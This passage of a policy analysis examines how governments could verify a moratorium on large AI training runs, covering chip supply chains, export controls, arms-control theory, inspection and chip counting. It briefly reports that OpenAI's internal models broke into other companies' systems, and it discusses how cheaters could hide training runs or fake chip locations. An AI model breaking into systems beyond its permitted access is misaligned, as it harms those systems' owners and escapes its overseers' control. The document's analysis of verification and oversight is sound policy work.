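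The MIRI draft gives more freedom to researchers, who could train small models on ordinary chips. The hardwired pause proposal instead suggests "scientific preserves" under international management, where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and open work. It also warns that existing developers could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them.

A complete stop to training may also be easier to check than a limit on it. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would have to establish how much training had taken place, not just whether any had. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, agrees that checking permitted training is arguably harder, but warns against putting most technical and political effort into inference-only checks. Governments that could verify only a total stop would have no way to allow limited training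 later.

### The supply chain behind both designs

Both designs rely on the fact that few companies can make advanced AI chips. Production begins with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that use it. Shipping one of these machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on a single German company, Zeiss, for the mirrors.

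The Taiwanese company TSMC uses these machines to make almost all of the world's advanced logic chips, the parts that do the calculating. Three firms, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds them data quickly enough. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins logic and memory into one component. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes from this that governments could track new chips and, if tracking failed, halt production. It also judges that nobody could currently make frontier AI chips in a secret factory, because the plant would be too large and complex.

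The best stage of chip production to restrict depends on how much other industry governments are willing to disrupt. In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its advanced logic production, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026). Halting all advanced logic production would therefore mostly affect phones, ordinary computers and other products, while halting packaging or memory production would mainly affect AI. A halt in packaging or memory could also spare some inference-only chips, because a chip with the model's parameters built into its circuits needs less external memory.

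ASML is the easiest company to monitor, but pressure on it would be among the slowest to take effect. It sells few machines, and *AI breakout time* points out that a $400 million sale is much easier to trace than the sale of a $40,000 chip. The Netherlands already requires export permits for the machines. But if ASML stopped deliveries, TSMC could go on printing chips with the equipment it has. *Building the Pause Button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, claims that the machines have remote kill switches, intended mostly for an invasion of Taiwan. If so, governments could act faster, but they would also halt production of everything else the machines make.

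To run this system, the United States and China would need the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan to cooperate. China does not recognise Taiwan's government, so inspections at TSMC's factories would have to take a form that both Beijing and Taipei could accept.

The concentration may not last, either. Fithian says China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs components from abroad. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that new chips would become substantially harder to track if production spread to more companies, and raises the more speculative possibility of a manufacturing method that doesn't need today's enormous factories. It still considers tracking new chips much easier than finding those already sold.

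### What export controls add

Governments already restrict this supply chain through export controls, though for a different purpose. The United States began to limit China's access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines in 2022. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* quotes the historian Chris Miller, who attributes the decision to the National Security Council's belief that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. The controls are meant to keep China behind, so by themselves they give China no reason to stop developing AI.

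Chip export controls provide some of the mechanisms a treaty would need. The Biden administration's diffusion rule limited chip purchases, measured in H100-equivalents. Even with special authorisation, companies from a middle group of countries could buy at most 100,000 for a given country by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by 2027, according to Steptoe's *The diffusion rule is retired but AI remains in geopolitical crosshairs*. The limits were meant to keep those countries at least a year behind the frontier. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule.

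In early 2026 the administration drafted a replacement that based licence terms on cluster size. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have received quick approval, while buyers of medium-sized clusters would have had to admit American inspectors. An organisation that wanted 200,000 or more in one country would have needed talks between governments. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that the Commerce Department withdrew the draft. Even so, American officials have considered making inspection a condition of sale, and a moratorium would impose a similar requirement on chip buyers everywhere.

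The policy has also changed too often for a treaty partner to rely on it. In January 2026 the department began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) includes an estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that its own factories would make that year. Inspectors would have to find these chips too, because they can be used for training.

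In November, however, the department tightened controls with its rule on rented chips, which preceded the Shenzhen summit. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their end users, and exporters need licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A court may strike down the rule. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reports that when the plan emerged, a lawyer told The Information that the department was widely thought to lack power over remote access. The House has passed a bill that would settle whether the department has that power.

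Export controls could help a moratorium most by giving other countries a reason to join. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, proposes that states could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. A country outside the agreement would then lose access to the hardware for inference as well as for training.

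When the United States uses the same controls against China, it weakens a future agreement by encouraging China to build a supply chain that no outsider can interrupt. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company was training its next Qwen models on its own chips (The Korea Times, *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, 2026). If China makes competitive chips entirely at home, the two governments could still agree on a halt, but inspectors would need access to Chinese factories and could no longer rely on ASML and TSMC.

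### Limits based on what AI can do

Governments could let training continue until a model reached a dangerous level of ability. A capability limit would target what people fear more directly than a FLOP limit, and it would allow large models that are harmless. But governments don't agree on how to define the level. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that the definition companies adopted at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul describes frontier AI relative to the most advanced existing models. That standard rises whenever somebody trains a stronger model, so a ban would need a fixed set of tests.

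Governments may also enforce a capability limit by restricting how companies use computing power. The first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The proposal suggests that one way to enforce the pause is to require companies to use all their computing power to run inference for outside customers, which an inspector can check without judging how capable a model is.

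Governments could also base a limit on the share of AI research that AI itself carries out. Such a limit would address the feedback loop that could lead to superintelligence, whatever the size of the training runs. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace the automation of AI research through international coordination. A report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, assesses their argument and recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures.

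The automation of AI research is hard to measure because it has no obvious unit. If AI writes nine-tenths of a company's code but people choose every experiment, one auditor might call the research 90% automated and another might say that automation had barely begun. Most of the evidence is also inside the companies. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends that they publish information on how automation is progressing, and notes that in 2020 OpenAI published detailed information on GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data.

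Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable, which is easier to measure. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for this and 19% for serving customers. The cap would shift computing power towards customers and safety research, and independent auditors would check the figures. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by about a year. They expect that to be too little on its own, and would use the year to put a longer-lasting arrangement in place, such as MIRI's. The auditors would have to judge why a company ran each experiment, which is difficult because much research on making models safer also makes them more useful. A FLOP limit doesn't require this judgment because it applies regardless of purpose.

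The strongest argument against waiting until AI reaches a given level of capability or automation is that too little time may remain. By the time AI is doing most AI research, governments may have only months to act, but inference-only chips could take up to four years to develop. Tests of capability and automation could help governments decide when to begin a moratorium, but governments would have to register chips and design replacements beforehand. Once the moratorium was in force, a limit in FLOP would be more practical than these tests, because developers know the size of a training run in advance.

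### Gains after pretraining and during inference

Developers can make a model much better after pretraining. Suppose somebody downloads gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI has released for anyone to run and modify, and trains it further on 16 unmonitored H100s. In five months they could add 10^23 FLOP, or 2% of the compute used in the original training. If a treaty counted this as a separate run, it would need approval but would fall well below the threshold for the ban, even though the resulting model might be stronger than any that a developer could legally train from scratch. Governments could close this gap by adding the earlier training to the total, or by setting a lower limit for further training of existing models.

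Inference-only chips would not fully solve this problem if they could load any model. A cheater could use legal chips to generate the trial answers for reinforcement learning, and a small hidden stock of old chips to adjust the parameters. Chips with one model built into their circuits would be of little help to the cheater after the first adjustment, because they couldn't run the altered model. A capability limit would cover improvements from any stage of training, as long as someone retested the model after each change.

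A developer can also get more from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem, running many copies or connecting it to other software. None of this adds to training FLOP, so it would not count toward the MIRI thresholds, and a plentiful supply of inference-only chips would encourage it. American export controls had a similar weakness. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that the controls focused on training and so left China with access to Nvidia's H20, a chip well suited to inference. *The Closing Window* lists inference scaling among the developments that could cause governments to lose their ability to restrain AI, and rates that loss as almost impossible to reverse.

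Capability tests only partly solve this problem, because the result depends on how much computation the testers allow. A model that fails a task in an hour might succeed if a thousand copies worked on it for a week. An automation trigger would work better because it would be based on the research that AI actually did, by whatever method. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how governments could also regulate inference directly, by checking individual requests, complete systems and the cloud services that sell them. But some of these checks require hardware that confirms a chip's location, so governments would need control of the chips first.

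Holliday says that inference-only chips would prevent AI from improving itself by training new models. But the chips would not stop thousands of copies of an approved model from searching for better training algorithms during the ten years. A cheater could then use those algorithms on a few old chips. For that reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as computation.

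## What governments must know before they can verify

A treaty can forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, but inspectors can enforce the limit only if they know what such a run looks like from outside. Governments need to know which activity is dangerous, what observable trace it leaves, and how soon harm could follow once that trace appears. If they are wrong about which activity is dangerous, the treaty could fail even if everyone obeyed it, because inspectors would be enforcing the wrong limit.

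Legal work can leave the same trace as a banned training run. A site with 100,000 H100s draws something like 140 megawatts, so a grid operator would know about it. But the chips draw similar power during inference, when they run finished models for customers, so inspectors could use electricity data to find the chips but not to tell what they are doing. They would need a sign that distinguishes training from inference, such as the heavy traffic between chips as they combine their updates. They would also need to know how far a cheater could reduce that traffic without ruining the training run, and this limit changes as developers invent new training methods.

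### Correct and complete declarations, checked in time

Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same problem for decades. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors check that each declaration is correct by counting fuel assemblies, sampling material and comparing the results with the operator's accounts. They also look for evidence that the declaration is complete.

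Completeness is harder to establish, and before 1991 the IAEA concentrated on correctness. After the Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a large secret enrichment programme while the agency was regularly checking the material Iraq had declared. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional protocol, under which a country lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and take samples that can reveal traces of enriched uranium.

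Inspectors also have to find a violation early enough for governments to respond. The IAEA estimates that a country could make a bomb from roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It aims to detect the loss of that much within a month if the material is ready for use, within three months if it is in spent fuel, and within a year if it is natural or low-enriched uranium. These deadlines are based on estimates of how long a country would need to turn each material into a weapon.

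An AI declaration would list chips, sites and workloads. It would be correct if, for example, a site listed as having 10,000 chips did have them and used them as the owner said. It would be complete if the country had no unlisted chips. Detection would be timely if inspectors could notice a forbidden run and governments could respond before it finished. By the calculation in the last section, 100,000 H100s need 23 days to reach 10^26 FLOP and 5.6 hours to reach 10^24. If inspectors took five days to notice and governments took ten more to act, they would stop the larger run eight days before it finished but would act about two weeks after the smaller one ended.

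Late detection is also a bigger problem with AI than with plutonium. An inspector who arrives late may still be able to find and seize plutonium, but a developer can copy a finished model to other countries within hours. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an analysis on the website War on the Rocks, concludes that a system that detects a training run only after the model has been copied provides information but no warning. Daley therefore wants evidence to be collected during training.

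AI has no accepted equivalent of the 8 kilograms of plutonium, which is why Scher and colleagues set their limit so low. Any figure in FLOP would also need revising as algorithms improved, whereas 8 kilograms of plutonium will be about as useful for making a bomb in ten years as it is now.

### Coe and Vaynman's model

Governments might understand a technology well and still refuse the inspections that a ban requires. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals rarely agree to build less. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply through such agreements. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why they rarely agree, because a country could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman think the main obstacle is that inspectors may also learn how to defeat the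 country they inspect.

In their model, country B can build a new weapon and country A can watch for it. The two divide benefits worth 1 in every period. They discount the future, so a benefit one period later is worth δ times as much, and all the benefits together are worth 1/(1 − δ). In any period B can spend k on a secret attempt to arm, which succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ. Without a deal, A may attack B or build more weapons of its own, and both count as costly conflict.

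In slightly simplified notation, a deal can deter B from cheating if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

S is the surplus from the deal, the total benefit minus what the two countries would get if the deal collapsed. N is the value of conflict to B once it has the new weapon, and P is what B gets when A punishes it. The left-hand side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating, since its cheating is exposed either when it succeeds or when A detects it. The right-hand side is what B can expect to gain. Coe and Vaynman call this condition the transparency requirement.

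Inspectors raise τ, but what they see may also help A in a conflict. A deal with inspectors must therefore pass a second test, the security requirement:

1 + δE + δ[λN + (1 − λ)R] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

E is the value of conflict to A while its inspectors have access. R is what B would get if it expelled the inspectors, tried to arm and failed. The left-hand side adds the benefits from the present period to what each country could get afterwards by breaking the deal. If the sum is greater than the total available, no division of the benefits will keep both countries in the deal.

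This example uses invented numbers to show how the two tests interact. Let δ = 0.9, which makes the total benefit 10, and let λ = 0.2, k = 0.1 and N = 8. Without a deal, the countries end up in a conflict that is worth 6 to A and 2 to B and wastes the other 2. S is therefore 2, and so is R. A's satellites alone would detect a failed attempt 30% of the time, and inspectors would raise this to 60%.

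| Monitoring | τ | Value of conflict to A and B | B's possible loss and gain from cheating | Security sum (at most 10) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 0.3 | 6 and 2 | 0.79 and 0.98 | Not needed | No deal, because B would cheat |
| Inspectors who learn little else | 0.6 | 6.5 and 1.5 | 1.22 and 1.07 | 9.63 | Deal |
| Inspectors who learn military secrets | 0.6 | 7 and 1 | 1.22 and 1.16 | 10.08 | No deal, because A could exploit what it learned |

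The inspectors in the last two rows are equally good at catching B. The deal fails in the last row only because the inspectors there also learn too much. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections exposed nothing of military value, the countries could always make a deal and would never need perfect monitoring.

How much inspection a moratorium needs depends heavily on N. A government would put N higher if it expected superintelligence to bring it lasting dominance. If N were 9.5 in the second row, inspectors would need a 68% chance of catching a failed attempt, and 60% would no longer be enough. A government that expected to lose control of superintelligence would put N lower, and if N were below about 7, satellites alone would deter it. A shared belief in the danger could therefore replace some of the inspection, but A must plan for what B believes, which may differ from what B's leaders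 say in public.

### Three attempts at inspection

Iraq nearly fit the last row of the table. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The Special Security Office, which hid Iraq's weapons work, also protected Saddam Hussein. Inspectors had to examine it to confirm that the programmes had ended, but what they learned could have helped the United States overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took Saddam's resistance as a sign that he had something to hide.

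While negotiating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms itself. The two sides agreed on narrower access. At one missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

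Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies could see a battleship under construction for years before it was ready. They reached no agreement on armies or aircraft. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that their cases are important, but not that fear of inspection caused all of that spending, since every case also had other causes. Still, the documents they cite show officials explicitly weighing this trade-off, which is fairly strong evidence that it affects real negotiations.

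### Where AI falls among military technologies

How much inspectors need to see, and how much else they learn by accident, depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 technologies on two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, given how the technology looks, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. When integration is high, an inspector checking one thing is likely to see many others.

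| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few technical obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with little or no inspection |
| **Military use is hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

Nuclear plants are hard to judge from outside because the same equipment can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Vaynman and Volpe argue that governments nonetheless accepted inspections because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they didn't raise a wider military risk. They also saw a benefit in showing Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

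Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the bottom right-hand corner, which they call the dead zone. Military and civilian AI systems may differ only in their code, and armed forces and businesses are adopting AI for so many purposes that access to the code could reveal a great deal. They suggest that governments regulate how states use AI instead of what they build. The understanding reached in Shenzhen follows this approach by saying that humans should take part in military decisions. But they concede that governments can respond to a breach of such a rule only after the damage is done, which would be too late for a system that nobody could control.

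Their forecast is less well supported than their history because they left out technologies that only enable or improve weapons, as AI often does. They also chiefly discuss limits on military AI, whereas a moratorium on large training runs would cover every purpose. Inspectors would have to tell training from inference and large runs from small ones, but not military models from civilian ones. That is still difficult, but it depends more on the hardware than on the user's intentions.

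Coe and Vaynman mention a similar idea in a footnote. The interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military, which would have made violations easy for spies to spot. But they would have had to give up cars and lorries. A ban on large training runs also means giving up something useful, better models, though that is a smaller loss.

A technology's place in the table can also change. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles that required inspections of missile and space-launch sites, because missiles and space launches used the same rockets and launch pads. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles were kept in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites, so American negotiators stopped asking for inspections. Inference-only chips could have a similar effect if training-capable chips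 became rare and had few legal uses.

Satellites were easy to classify in the 1960s, but by the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. If AI follows the same path, governments will find inspections harder to accept each year as armies and industries use it in more of their work.

### The argument that AI cannot be capped

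Some critics think AI is by its nature unsuited to arms control. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, describe it as a general-purpose capability, comparable to an industrial base. The same model can draft a legal document, write fraudulent emails and help to design a protein on the same day, and an inspector would see no change in any inventory. They say that countries compete in chip time, trained models, engineers and electricity, and that inspectors can't usefully monitor or limit any of these. They disclose in a footnote that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote this part of the article after a conversation with one of them, and that they edited it.

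A moratorium on training restricts how developers make new models, so governments don't need to track what each model does from day to day. Daley calls a large frontier training run "a reasonably visible industrial event", because it needs chips, power and coordination and can produce evidence before the model is finished. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also requires governments to find out who has the chips, because it would place strict controls on them, including those already sold and those that customers rent through the cloud.

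Critics answer that restricted chips still get past enforcement. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a review of public tenders found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. These cases show that current controls are weak, but a cheater would need far more computing power than they involved to train a frontier model.

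The reply covers large runs on chips governments know about. It doesn't cover a stolen model, which leaves nothing to count, or a run small enough to fit on unregistered chips. Daley defends training computation only as a near-term indicator, because algorithms improve and models can gain abilities during inference.

Dodge and Hochberg also object on political grounds that China would sign a treaty to slow the United States down and then cheat, while American courts held American companies to it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, neither side has to be trustworthy, as long as cheating is likely enough to be detected and a response follows. The second condition is less certain to be met. As Dodge and Hochberg point out, other countries knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and failed to act.

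### Inspection, espionage and doubt

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. But according to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and neither came from seismology. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

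Daley applies this history to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a certain size. He warns that the evidence an inspector needs would also contain secrets. Records of chip use could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national-security work. The risk grows as analysis improves. Even a series of summary reports might reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and a rival could store the reports and reanalyse them later with stronger AI.

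He also warns that opponents of an agreement can exploit any remaining doubt. In the test-ban debate, they pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by detonating it in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and they chose the ones most favourable to a cheater. Opponents of an AI treaty could similarly cite every conceivable way of hiding a run as proof that verification had failed.

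These problems make each other worse. A country that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves more doubt. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand stricter inspection, which increases the fear of espionage. In the numerical example, a 60% chance of detection was enough for a deal, so a legislature that insisted on certainty could block an agreement that would have worked.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* helps show which technical advances would ease the problem. Better satellites make agreements easier because they collect the same images with or without a treaty. Inspection tools are easier to accept when the inspected country can confirm exactly what they record. Some information is dangerous however carefully inspectors handle it. A list of military bases is also a list of targets, and a declaration of every large data centre would be one too.

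Daley wants any monitoring system to let the inspected country check what inspectors collected and kept. He also wants researchers to test how much the system leaks under repeated questioning. He doesn't claim this would work against a determined state, and he assumes that both governments want early warning of each other's progress. A leading country that expected its advantage to become permanent would have little reason to share information about its progress.

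### What governments' own experts can see

Governments cannot settle such questions without specialists of their own, and the United States has few. The Biden administration created an AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department in 2023, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

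The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a budget of $10 million a year. At 2025 prices, that would buy about 320 H100s, whereas Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra. The budget has not changed in three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill in Congress would provide $20 million, though its sponsor, Representative Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends at least $84 million and a staff of 184. Hiring is also difficult, because people who can test frontier models could earn much more at the companies that build them.

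The centre has also had trouble keeping its leaders and its independence. In April 2026, the administration removed a new director within days. His replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now acting director. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cites two former officials who said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. A foreign government might hesitate to rely on findings that the White House could influence, especially under a treaty.

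Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the American centre's funding and over three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*; the Associated Press puts the budget ratio at about eight to one. The institute tests unreleased models, and OpenAI and Anthropic credited it with finding several vulnerabilities in their 2026 models but credited none to the American centre. The institute has no direct regulatory powers, however, and according to Transformer, neither companies nor the rest of the US government have any legal duty to listen to the American centre.

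China's nearest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. It is a network of existing universities and institutes, so it is hard to compare with a single government laboratory. An agreement between the United States and China would probably require each side to name a technical body that could negotiate thresholds and judge the other's evidence, and neither has an obvious candidate.

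These bodies would also need data that the companies hold. IFP lists how a company divides its computing power, how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones, and how much each part of training contributes to progress. Few laws require companies to disclose any of this. California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, but neither law would have required OpenAI to report that its internal models broke into other companies' systems in July 2026.

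Testing also tends to come late, because evaluators usually receive a model after its developer has trained it and may already be using it internally. The American centre seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos only days before the government's restrictions took it offline, and the test results apparently had little influence on the decision. New tests also take time to design. IFP cites data suggesting that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months, and estimates made in 2026 put the doubling time lower. Even at the slower rate, the length would more than triple during a year spent preparing a test. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, say that AI laboratories can now change global security faster than governments can design rules.

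Evaluators may not agree on how fast AI is improving. Anthropic's measurements suggested that its Mythos models had raised the rate of progress, while independent tests by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Governments that wanted to trigger a moratorium at a certain rate of progress would first have to decide which measurements to rely on.

Rival governments can start building this knowledge before they agree on a treaty. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley recommends similar joint technical tests for AI, but in short cycles, because he doubts that governments will have twenty years to develop the methods.

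## Finding and counting AI chips

Before inspectors can check what chips are doing, they need a list of the chips and their locations. No government has published one. Chip makers know what they sold, customs offices know part of what crossed their borders, and cloud companies know what they run. A coalition of governments would have to combine these records, visit the sites and search for any missing chips.

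### From the factory to the inspected site

The count would begin with production records. Chip makers depend on one another for parts, so inspectors could check one company's figures against another's. For example, an Nvidia Blackwell chip contains eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI. If memory makers shipped eight million stacks for these chips, Nvidia could have made at most one million chips. If it reported only 900,000, inspectors would ask what happened to the other 800,000 stacks. Some would have gone into chips that failed their tests, and the packaging company should have records of those failures.

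Sales records show who first bought each chip. In Appendix D of the MIRI draft treaty, Scher and colleagues set out a search plan in which governments collect several years of these records from chip designers, such as Nvidia and Huawei, and from server manufacturers. They expect that even a secret government project will have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Foreign inspectors could check only samples of the records, which would expose fewer commercial secrets.

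Officials can use customs records to track chips across a border. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received (Fortune, 2025). American officials wanted to make sure that the servers reached their intended destinations and were not sent on to China. But customs officers cannot track a chip once its owner resells it inside the country.

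Every owner of more than 16 H100-equivalents would then have to declare them. Governments could compare each declaration with the sales records, and a company that had bought 5,000 chips but declared 4,000 would have to account for the rest. Inspectors would visit the declared sites to count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras so that nobody could remove chips unnoticed. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification, inspectors could start almost immediately with current technology if governments let them in.

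Chips might eventually report their own locations. Servers in known places would send a chip a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret key. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds would mean the chip was at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. The main weakness, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is that someone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Chips already in use would also need new firmware (the built-in software that controls them), and Scher and colleagues note that owners could decline to install it.

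### What a gap in the count can prove

Once inspectors have visited the declared sites, they can compare the number of chips made with the number found:

Unexplained chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips in storage or transit − chips counted at declared sites

Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts and call the difference between recorded and verified stock "material unaccounted for". Suppose makers recorded producing one million chips of a certain type. Owners can prove they destroyed 30,000, warehouses hold 50,000, and inspectors count 890,000 at declared sites. That leaves 30,000 unaccounted for. If the production records could be wrong by up to 1%, or 10,000 chips, at least 20,000 are still missing.

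Inspectors can't tell from the gap who has the missing chips or what they are doing with them. Owners may have scrapped broken chips without keeping records. The 30,000 chips could also belong to 1,875 small firms with 16 each, none of which would have to declare them. Or they could all be in one hidden data centre, where they could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 18 hours. A gap of this size is a good reason to search but not proof of a violation.

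Even a perfect match would not prove that the declarations were complete. Chips that a factory made without recording them would be missing from both sides of the calculation, so the accounts would still balance. Inspectors would therefore need access to factories and to their suppliers' records, in China as well as in Taiwan.

Journalists have already found one such gap. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and late 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites, according to reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but Epoch AI's estimates include the possibility that none did. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, says the company's ownership is opaque and its owners may have ties to China, which adds to the suspicion but doesn't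 show where the chips are.

Comparing two countries' trade statistics can reveal possible smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so importers there may have had little reason to hide them from customs. But two customs offices can value or classify the same goods differently, so investigators would need records of individual shipments to determine whether smuggling explains the gap.

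### How many chips there are

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a figure that The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates to 8 January 2026. Epoch AI's later report on smuggling implies a stock of about 22 million at the end of 2025, because it describes 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3% of the total. The January figure may have been lower partly because, at the time, Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's sales stopped at October.

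Nvidia does not regularly publish how many chips it sells. Epoch AI takes the company's quarterly revenue, estimates how much came from each model, and divides by an estimated price. If Nvidia earned $12 billion from a chip, it sold 300,000 of them at a price of $40,000, or 400,000 at $30,000. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also includes estimates for Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, of which Amazon's is the least certain. It leaves out smaller makers and doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired.

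For most of these figures, Epoch AI's 90% range runs from about two-thirds of the central estimate to about 1.5 times it. An error that large in the estimated total of 22 million chips would put the stock anywhere between 15 and 33 million. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would be less than half a percent of the total, so a coalition could not detect it by subtracting declared chips from a public estimate. The coalition would need the chipmakers' records of individual chips.

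China's computing power is harder to measure. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats public data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because coverage is limited and the infrastructure is opaque. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production from its supply of memory, which limits how many chips it can finish. By this estimate, Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Half of the 2026 chips use slower memory that Chinese factories can make in large amounts. Another 430,000 depend on a stockpile of foreign memory and on memory smuggled in 2025, 240,000 on new high-bandwidth memory from Chinese factories, and 80,000 on further smuggling.

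Those 1.5 million chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in the same year. At the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, the share is at most 6%. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, which supports the total but not the breakdown. Other Chinese companies, including Alibaba, design AI chips, so Huawei's production is not all of China's.

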